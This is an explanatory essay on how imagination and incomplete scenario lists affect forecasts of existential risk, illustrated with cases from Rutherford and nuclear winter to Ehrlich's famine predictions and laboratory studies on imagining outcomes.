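# Imagination in existential-risk forecasts: what authors leave out and how to check their scenarios

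## How imagination enters an existential-risk forecast

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He included nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts and badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human mind), but excluded disasters from which humanity could recover, even a world war fought with conventional weapons. Researchers have since tried to estimate the probabilities of these outcomes, partly to decide which dangers deserve money and attention first. Each estimate is a forecast, meaning a probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 5% chance of human extinction before 2100.

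A scenario describes a sequence of events that leads to a possible future. For example, a laboratory alters a virus, a technician carries it home, and the vaccine comes too late. A scenario may or may not include a probability.

Forecasters usually prefer to start with how often something has happened before. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed. The similar drivers are the reference class, and their crash rate is the base rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, to show what forecasts of extinction lack. Asteroids are the exception because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and, since the system is purely physical, can extrapolate from them to the large impacts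 that nobody has seen. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

The base rate of human extinction, zero in hundreds of thousands of years, offers some reassurance about volcanoes and comets, but much less about technologies that did not exist for most of that period. Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, when some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The record is also subject to selection bias, because only survivors can consult it and they will find a history of survival however dangerous the past was.

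### What forecasters use instead of counting

When forecasters cannot estimate a risk by counting past events, they rely on judgement about the futures they can imagine. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources for *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* and found that 45% of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Forecasts that use models also depend on judgement. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

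One method in the review makes the role of imagination explicit. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who study ways of estimating extinction risk, describe an assessor who imagines one way for humanity to die out, then asks how representative that story is of all possible futures and of the futures that end in extinction. The assessor repeats this until the extinction stories seem more or less exhausted, then estimates what share of all futures they make up. The method's weak point is deciding when to stop, because an assessor who runs out of ideas can't easily tell whether the list is complete or they are just tired.

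Forecasters of ordinary events can learn from their mistakes. After an election, anyone can compute a forecast's Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and over many elections they show which forecasters to trust. Forecasters of human extinction can't build such a record. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on extinction, since the winner could never collect. The forecasting site Metaculus does run a question on it but, as Beard and colleagues note, asks users to answer in good faith because it can't reward a correct prediction of extinction. Survival is observable, but it is weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast, because someone who gave extinction a 10% chance also thought survival was 90% likely.

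A forecaster's good record on other questions is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting existential risk than one might hope. The essay in AI as Normal Technology describes two hypothetical forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, so she overstates every risk smaller than that, some of them enormously. An examiner would need about a trillion forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of telling them apart by their Brier scores. This result concerns small probabilities. A forecaster who says 20% when the truth is 2% would be easier to catch, if she makes the same mistake on questions that eventually get settled.

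Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide public policy, though they do not object to them as an academic activity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes the opposite view, citing the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to support them either. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and rough expert judgement may be the only evidence available. This argument seems hard to reject, since a government that ignores every estimate still acts on some view of the danger. But it only supports using rough numbers in general, not any particular number.

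### Three different complaints

Critics who call a forecast "limited by imagination" may mean that it omits a possible future, gives one the wrong weight, or describes one that nobody has fully grasped. A forecast can have any one of these faults without the others.

Even specialists who know the stakes leave things out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model neglected what one ingredient, lithium-7, would do in the explosion, and it turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

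Sometimes the future missing from a forecast is one that experts refuse to consider. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by the risk researcher David Manheim, who asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called the outcome impossible, now arguing that public health responses would always be good enough. Imagining the scenario had replaced a reflexive denial with a claim that other people could examine.

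Forecasters usually allow for omissions by including a catch-all category, which holds the probability of futures nobody has listed. Bostrom put "something unforeseen" on his list of ways the world could end because he thought it would be foolish to feel sure that anyone had already thought of all the serious risks. The philosopher Toby Ord also included unforeseen risks in his book *The Precipice*, where he put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. In a critical review of the book, Fodor (2020) breaks that number down into about ten percentage points for AI whose goals conflict with human interests, three for engineered pandemics, and most of the remainder for unforeseen and "other" man-made risks. Ord offered the figures as orders of magnitude rather than precise estimates, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes.

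Both of these entries cover only dangers. A catch-all for the whole future must also cover developments that would prevent a catastrophe, because forecasters can overlook those as easily as threats. For example, they may not think of a treaty that holds or a technical obstacle that stops a weapon from working.

A forecaster can also list the right futures and weigh them badly. Bostrom suspected that people have a good-story bias. If they judge what is plausible from films and novels, they will overrate futures that make good films and novels. Heroes defeating an army of robots will seem more plausible than humanity dying out without warning or a successor, which makes a poor plot. He suggested moving some credence from dramatic futures to dull ones, and thought this might raise the total risk. Whether it raises or lowers the total surely depends on which stories a forecaster has absorbed.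 If the gripping story is the catastrophe, the same correction would lower the total. Psychologists have also found in the laboratory that picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely. Bostrom only supposed that the bias exists, and he called the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous.

The remaining complaint comes from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who spent years after Hiroshima trying to describe what had happened there. In "Commandments in the Atomic Age", a 1957 essay excerpted on Aphelis, he wrote that "we are unable to conceive what we can construct". He called this disparity between making and imagining the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire. In a passage quoted in Political Theology Network's *Gunther Anders as Prophet*, the gap is also between knowledge and conscience. A person can know that a chain of events might kill everyone and still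 not feel the moral seriousness of it.

An essay in Prospect applied the idea to AI in September 2026. It observes that people associate nuclear war with the mushroom cloud and pandemics with morgues, while the public hears about loss of control over a superintelligence in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. But the essay also notes that the people hurrying AI along imagine a great deal, including the end of disease and a life beyond Earth, so the problem may be a clash between two ways of imagining the end.

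A probability calculation doesn't capture Anders's gap. Someone can sincerely give a well-reasoned estimate of 10% and still feel nothing. Closing the gap requires vivid material, such as testimony, pictures and particular people, but vividness may also lead a forecaster to give a listed future too much weight. A film that makes extinction feel real could worsen its audience's estimate of how likely it is. Anyone who wants to fix a forecaster's imagination therefore has to say whether they mean to fix the lack of feeling or the probability estimate.

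### The arithmetic of an incomplete list

For omissions and wrong weights there is some simple mathematics. Ord and colleagues begin with a scientific report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, the report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument behind the estimate is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

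where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The second term comes to one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all of the risk now sits in the possibility that the report is mistaken.

The same formula works for lists. Replace A with L, for "the future that arrives is one the forecaster listed":

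P(X) = P(X|L)P(L) + P(X|not L)P(not L)

Suppose a forecaster lists a range of good and bad futures that together hold 80% of the probability, and a tenth of that 80% belongs to futures that end in doom, meaning an existential catastrophe. The listed futures then contribute 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points, to the total probability of doom. The other 20% belongs to the catch-all for unlisted futures, and the total also depends on how much of that 20% is doom.

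| Doom as a share of the unlisted remainder | From listed futures | From unlisted futures | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 points | 0 points | 8% |
| 10% | 8 points | 2 points | 10% |
| 50% | 8 points | 10 points | 18% |

A forecaster who forgets about the remainder will probably announce 10%, because the listed futures then seem to be the only ones. But 10% is correct only if the unlisted futures are exactly as dangerous as the listed ones. It is too high if the forecaster was good at thinking of disasters and poor at thinking of escapes, since the remainder is then safer than the list. If the worst dangers are the ones nobody has thought of, it is too low. Announcing 8% is also a mistake, because it assumes that everything unlisted ends well, and any error from that assumption makes the forecast too low.

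Imagining too few scenarios makes a forecast more uncertain, but we can't tell from that alone whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the listed scenarios cover 80% of the probability, the chance of doom within them is 10%, and we know nothing about the other 20%, then the total chance of doom could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. If the list covered 95% of the probability, with the same 10% chance of doom within it, the range would be only 9.5% to 14.5%.

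This is consistent with Ord and colleagues, whose correction raises the risk estimate because they were discussing very low estimates, and almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. They add that the same reasoning lowers very high estimates. They thought the correction hardly mattered for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but that assumes the chance of a flaw is tiny. A list of possible futures for the next century could easily miss a fifth of the probability, and then the correction matters at 10% as well.

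Giving listed scenarios the wrong probabilities can distort a forecast as much as leaving scenarios out. Suppose the listed scenarios cover 80% of the probability and unlisted ones cover the other 20%. If doom should have 5% of the probability within the list, but a memorable story has doubled that to 10%, correcting the error lowers the total probability of doom by 4 percentage points. Reducing doom's share of the unlisted scenarios from 20% to zero would lower the total by the same amount.

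The 80% is itself a guess, since nobody can count the futures that nobody has listed. The essay in AI as Normal Technology makes a similar point, that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. The formula's result is therefore no more trustworthy than the guess, but the formula can still expose an assumption that a single figure hides. A second forecaster, working separately, can provide some indirect evidence about the 80%. If the second forecaster lists a dozen serious futures that the first one missed, the first list covered less than its author supposed. Close agreement between the lists is mildly reassuring, though less so if both forecasters read the same books.

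For any forecast of this kind, we can ask what imagination added or distorted, and what checks the forecaster could have made at the time. The second question guards against hindsight, since almost any omission looks careless once the missing event has happened. Ord and colleagues describe several checks that do not depend on knowing the outcome. If a method also predicts smaller, more common disasters, those predictions can be compared with the historical record. Other people can redo the work independently, without seeing the first answer. An assessment can also use a blue team that tries to judge the risk objectively and a red team that tries to show the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work over several rounds and revise their estimates as they go.

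## Forecasts that left something out: atomic energy and famine

Even people who know their subjects well can leave important developments out of their forecasts. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the atom as a source of power, twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich gave too little weight to the developments that would prevent famine, and predicted famines far larger than any that followed.

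### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian reported the remark two days later in *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

Rutherford had in mind a machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently built to fire protons at nuclei. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so most of the protons cause no reaction, and the beam uses far more energy than the few successful hits release. The physics blog post *Advent calendar 23* (Backreaction, 2011) compares the idea to fuelling an engine with antimatter from a particle accelerator, and calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context.

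Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the article briefly mentioned neutrons, which physicists had discovered the year before. A neutron has no charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it. Szilard recalled that he was crossing a street when he thought of an element that would absorb one neutron and emit two. Those two would cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. It would take about seventy doublings to get from one atom to a useful amount of energy, an increase that *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts at more than 20 factors of ten.

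H. G. Wells had already imagined the consequences in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote in 1913. In it, atomic weapons give an attacker such an advantage that the survivors have to form a world government. Szilard read the novel in 1932 and later said he kept his patent on the chain reaction secret because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean.

Szilard was only partly right. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through Szilard's patent on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and found that most of it describes a device that wouldn't work. Its main example alternates between carbon and beryllium, and needs pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the chain never grows. Szilard also suggested a version that would grow, but it absorbs energy instead of releasing it. He knew of no element that behaved the way he wanted. Wellerstein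 thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the whole thing.

Neither man knew about fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into large pieces. Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium in the laboratory since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before news of fission broke. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of one within about a week of the news.

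Rutherford's remark was therefore right about the methods he knew. His error was to treat those methods as the only ones, which amounts to giving no probability to the unlisted futures in the previous section's formula. He kept repeating the claim until he died in 1937. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately suspected otherwise, and there is evidence that he warned a minister in the War Office that nuclear energy might one day matter in war. Ord replies that this makes no difference to the public, who heard only the dismissals.

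One simple check would have been to ask for a number. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells how Szilard got the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility. Rabi pressed him again, and Fermi said "remote" meant 10%. Szilard and Fermi could roughly agree on that figure and still disagree about what to do. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

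### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The scientists who built the bomb did imagine it ending the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would produce heat unprecedented on Earth. This heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would fuse the nuclei around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer went to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they concluded that only further experiments could confirm that it wouldn't happen.

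A chain reaction in air could sustain itself only if the burning air gained energy faster than it lost it. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of that energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it away as x-rays. Air is transparent to these x-rays, so the energy escapes. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a classified report. They calculated a safety factor, the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production, and found that losses always exceeded gains, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose.

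Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three had to estimate it from the size of the nucleus. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured it in the 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. The estimate was therefore cautious, but nobody could have confirmed that before the first test.

In another post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein quotes the 1946 report's uneasy ending. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted more work on the subject and in effect added a catch-all, because they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had made the same point that year before a planned underwater test, writing that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in new territory.

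In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood worked out what conditions any self-sustaining nuclear fire in the air or sea would have to meet. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them. This kind of argument is more useful than a longer list of ways the planet might burn because, if the physics is right, it also covers ways that nobody has thought of.

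The danger Teller imagined turned out not to exist. The scientists were right to investigate it, but Ord has reservations about how they did so. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the people judging whether the bomb was safe to build wanted it for their country. The Castle Bravo test later showed that scientists of the same calibre could get a thermonuclear calculation badly wrong. Ord suggests that the project should have used an independent second team and a red team.

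### The smoke that nobody counted

By the 1960s nuclear war was an obvious threat to civilisation, and strategists had spent years studying its effects. They listed blast, fire, fallout and eventually damage to the ozone layer. But according to a report from the US National Academies, assessments before the early 1980s left out the effects of smoke from the fires. When researchers studied the fires, they considered only the immediate damage from burning and heat.

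The chemist Paul Crutzen had been collecting smoke in Brazil to find out how much carbon dioxide came from burning forests. According to the American Institute of Physics, he then reviewed a 1975 Academy report on nuclear war and worried that it concentrated on dust without fully accounting for smoke from burning cities and forests. He and John Birks circulated a draft about the smoke in early 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima, and published it that June. Further calculations soon suggested that smoke could keep large regions below freezing for perhaps months, even in summer. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* credits the name "nuclear winter" to Richard Turco, one of the scientists involved.

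Nobody needed a new discovery to foresee that smoke from a nuclear war could dim sunlight. People had known for decades that smoke from great forest fires could do so thousands of miles away, and it was well known that nuclear weapons start fires. Researchers had even studied what nuclear war might do to the climate. *Nuclear winter*, in Physics Today, cites a 1965 Hudson Institute report and a 1966 RAND study on the atmosphere and climate. The field seems to have lacked someone who knew about both smoke and bombs. Showing the assessments to specialists in neighbouring fields might have exposed the gap much sooner, but more review by weapons experts probably wouldn't have.

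Scientists still don't know how severe a nuclear winter would be or how long it would last, though Ord considers human extinction a real possibility. Any 1970 estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war left out nuclear winter, which many researchers now regard as the main way such a war could cause extinction.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone began, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate".

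Famines did occur in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere. They killed an estimated few million people over the decade, around a hundredth of the number Ehrlich had predicted, and the world death rate fell. In *The Population Explosion* (1990), he and Anne Ehrlich defended the warning by saying that at least 200 million people had died of hunger and hunger-related diseases since 1968. That total doesn't support his prediction that the death rate would rise, because it covers two decades and includes deaths from chronic undernourishment, which was already killing people on a vast scale when he made the prediction.

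Plant breeders had developed short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich had written that he didn't see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. By then India had added most of that number, without famine on anything like the scale he described.

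Birth rates also fell, from about five children per woman worldwide in the late 1960s to a little over three by 1990. Ehrlich had expected voluntary family planning to fail. Still, smaller families can't have done much to prevent famine in the 1970s, since most of the people who needed food then were already alive in 1968. The harvests mattered more at first, with the fall in births becoming more important later.

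Ehrlich's book discusses both the new grains and family planning, but argues that extra food would only delay famine unless population growth stopped. He considered these developments and gave them too little weight. This differs from leaving out the smoke, and longer brainstorming would not have fixed it. Checking the base rate might have helped. No recorded famine had killed even a hundred million people, so a forecast of several hundred million deaths in one decade needed much stronger evidence than the trend in population.

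The book also contains scenarios, including one that ends in nuclear war. The Ehrlichs had said that these were not predictions, and in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009) they called including them the book's biggest tactical error, because critics had treated them as failed forecasts. This is a fair complaint about the scenarios, but the opening page was a forecast. A forecast that overlooks a way to avoid disaster can lead to deaths if people act on it. Ehrlich endorsed a scheme for sorting countries by whether food aid could save them, and its inventors had put India among the hopeless cases.

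### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether resources would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at that September's prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, yet the real price of all five metals fell. Together they lost more than half their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

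Simon argued that scarcity raises prices, and that higher prices encourage people to find new deposits, recycle or switch to other materials. He didn't need to predict any particular invention. In effect, he thought it likely that people would find solutions nobody had listed yet, because they had done so in earlier shortages.

But one bet over one decade is weak evidence of which man had the better theory. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed it over ten-year periods going back to 1900 in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Simon also had some luck, such as the collapse in 1985 of an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin. Over the very long run, many commodities have become cheaper in real terms, which favours Simon, so the result depends on the dates and goods chosen.

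Metal prices are also a poor measure of famine. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon another bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of grain per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself rather than on conditions that might affect it. The famine forecast was wrong about the death rate, and would have been wrong even if Simon had lost the first bet.

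### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford notes that scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the candidates. He finds that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence they already had, including theories that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position, at least when they theorise about things far removed from observation.

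One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that the parts of a parent's body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and build similar parts in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. The evidence Darwin had did not rule this out.

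Critics reply that far more people are looking for alternatives now than in Darwin's time, so past failures may be a bad guide to today's science. Stanford answers that professional training, peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists less willing to explore strange ideas, though neither side can easily count the ideas that scientists haven't thought of.

The argument applies only partly to lists of catastrophes. Finding the right theory of heredity overturns its rivals, but learning about nuclear winter gave nobody a reason to drop engineered pandemics from the list. A forecaster who misses one danger may still be right about the others. A broad category can also cover mechanisms that its author never imagined, as "nuclear war" covered the smoke that would cause nuclear winter. The category then still belongs on the list, but its estimated probability may be badly wrong.

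Stanford's argument applies most directly to claims of safety. Someone who says that a technology can't cause a catastrophe, because every known way it could do so has been ruled out, is reasoning by elimination, as Darwin did. People understood Rutherford to be dismissing atomic energy in this way, and the 1946 report was right to admit that its own argument had the same weakness. Claims of inevitable doom also rely on elimination. To predict famine, Ehrlich had to rule out every way of feeding people, and he ruled out the ones he knew too quickly.

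### One in thirty for the unforeseen

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that an unforeseen man-made risk causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. He gives the same figure for engineered pandemics and a far lower one, 1 in 1,000, for nuclear war. His separate estimate for other man-made risks that people have already thought of is 1 in 50.

Ord justifies the entry by imagining what scientists in 1930 would have listed as the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the man-made dangers in his book, because nobody had discovered fission, genetic engineering was decades away, and the electronic computer did not exist. Ord sees no sign that the development of powerful technologies has slowed since then, so he expects more surprises.

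This is a good reason for the entry to be above zero, but it doesn't justify the figure of 1 in 30. Even if the scientists of 1930 would have missed nuclear weapons, we can't infer from this how likely those weapons were to destroy humanity, and so far they haven't. Ord has to estimate that likelihood by judgement, as he does for the listed risks. He also imagines asking only scientists. Wells had written about atomic bombs before 1930, but he had also written about a Martian invasion, and a forecaster would have needed some way to tell which of his novels to take seriously.

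### Cases picked with hindsight

The forecasts by Rutherford, the nuclear strategists and Ehrlich are well known because they got something wrong. Anyone who collects such cases will find that forecasters omit or underrate things, because the cases were chosen for those errors. An author can use Rutherford and the smoke to argue that people are too calm, or Ehrlich to argue that they are too alarmed. Neither selection shows how often forecasters make such errors, or whether the errors usually make the risk look too small or too large. Both also leave out successful forecasts, such as the oil shock that planners at Shell anticipated.

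Ord's question about 1930 is a little better because it starts from a date rather than a mistake. But he still chose a date just before several dangerous inventions, and he counts only the dangers. The scientists of 1930 would probably also have missed many of the advances that made people safer. Penicillin had little use outside the laboratory, and few would have expected doctors to eradicate smallpox within fifty years. Some would have included dangers that never arrived in the form people feared, such as fleets of bombers gassing whole cities in the next war.

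A fairer test would choose lists published by a fixed date, without looking at how they turned out, and score every entry and every omission. Even then, the result would mostly concern wars, famines and epidemics that people survived, and researchers would have to argue separately that lists of extinction risks go wrong in the same way.

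## Laboratory experiments on imagining and listing outcomes

Psychologists running laboratory experiments can assign people to imagine particular outcomes before anyone knows what will happen, which avoids the hindsight that affects a collection of famous mistakes. The experiments deal with elections, invented illnesses and cars that won't start, which are very different from human extinction. But these experiments provide the most direct evidence that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, and that people overlook possibilities missing from a list.

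### Picturing an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who had imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than students who had imagined Ford winning did. Carter did win, so the exercise may have made some predictions more accurate. The effect still shows a weakness in the students' judgement, because imagining a victory gave them no new information about the election.

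In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined outcome, which made no further difference.

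In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested scenarios about people's own lives on 206 students and 79 homeowners. Students who imagined being arrested for a crime later thought they were more likely to be arrested. In one version, a caller asked them about this that evening in what seemed to be an unrelated survey, and none of the students reported noticing the connection. This makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the experimenter. The homeowners either heard about the benefits of cable television or imagined themselves enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

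Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness said to be spreading on campus. Some read that it had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others that it had symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easily pictured illness thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. Those who struggled to imagine the other version thought they were less likely to catch it. A forecaster who struggles to picture an unfamiliar kind of catastrophe may therefore think it less likely than one who never tried.

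Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, later tested whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible. They had 30 students imagine meetings that might happen to them within five years. Each meeting combined a randomly chosen person, place and object that the student knew, so that the event would be new to them. A day later, the students pictured half of the events four times and the other half once, then rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant events and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. These effects are fairly large by the usual standard (0.89 and 0.72, measured against the variation in the students' responses), but the rise for neutral events was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the students rated plausibility, we can't infer how many percentage points repetition would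 add to a probability.

A later experiment from the same laboratory, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found a similar rise, from 2.60 to 2.93. Nobody seems to have directly replicated Carroll's election experiment. It is not among the 58 studies on the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page of FORRT's atlas of replication attempts. About half of the retested findings on that page have at least one recorded failure to replicate. Researchers may choose doubtful findings to retest, but these failures are still a reason not to rely on Carroll's result alone.

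Repeatedly imagining a different version of a past event can make that version seem less plausible. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, had students imagine different versions of things that had happened to them, such as a friend's credit card working when it had actually failed. After four repetitions, these alternatives were easier to imagine and more detailed, but seemed less plausible than after one. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that repetition drew attention to how far each alternative departed from what had happened. People can't make that comparison when they imagine the future.

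Whether imagining an event makes it more believable also depends on what people already know. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, had 32 young adults choose everyday events that clearly did or did not fit their plans for the next month. Imagining each event three times added detail but did not change participants' belief that it would happen. In a second experiment, which used events that people were unsure about, belief rose. Catastrophes are more like these uncertain events than those in the first experiment. They are also emotional, and people have no real version against which to correct the imagined one, so repetition could well make them more believable, although none of these experiments used a catastrophe.

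### How memory supplies the picture

The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. This often works reasonably well, because common events tend to come to mind easily. But an event may also come to mind easily because someone has just watched a film about it or written a scenario in which it happens.

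In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect who claimed that his DNA matched the evidence by coincidence. They took the claim more seriously when the wording of the statistic made it easy to imagine other people who would also match, even though some of the differences in wording should not have mattered.

Ease of imagining can't fully explain how plausible an event seems. In De Brigard and colleagues' experiment, alternatives to past events became easier to imagine but seemed less plausible. Szpunar and Schacter found that the students whose plausibility ratings rose most tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal. These are correlations, so they don't show which of these changes, if any, raised the ratings.

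Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining the Future*, offer a fuller account of how people judge a risk they have never met. In their model, a person either remembers a reliable statistic and reports it, or remembers some experience and uses it to simulate the new event. Experiences compete to be remembered, and those that seem more similar to the event are more likely to win. Similar experiences also make the event easier to simulate. The average estimate is

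estimate = (1 − θ)π + θ × Σ r(e)σ(e)

where π is the statistic and θ is the chance that the person relies on experience instead. For each experience e, r(e) is the chance of remembering it and σ(e) is the chance that it leads to a successful simulation. The Σ means adding up over all experiences.

Suppose someone asked about a new disease can draw on only two memories. A relative's stay in hospital comes to mind 60% of the time and then lets them picture a death from the disease half the time. A flood comes to mind 40% of the time and helps only a tenth of the time. Their estimate from memory is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. If the statistic is 1% and they are equally likely to use it or their memories, their average estimate is 17.5%. Another memory that doesn't help them picture the disease, such as losing a job, would lower this average by sometimes coming to mind instead of the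 hospital. Irrelevant experiences can therefore raise or lower an estimate.

The idea came from three surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020, before vaccines were available. Bordalo and colleagues asked how many of 1,000 people who caught Covid would die. The median answer was equivalent to 3.3% and the mean to 8.6%, while scientists put the figure at about 0.68%. People who had recently been in hospital for a reason other than Covid gave an average of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Respondents who gave the highest estimates of how many Americans have red hair were more pessimistic about Covid than those who gave the lowest, which is hard to explain by what they knew about the disease.

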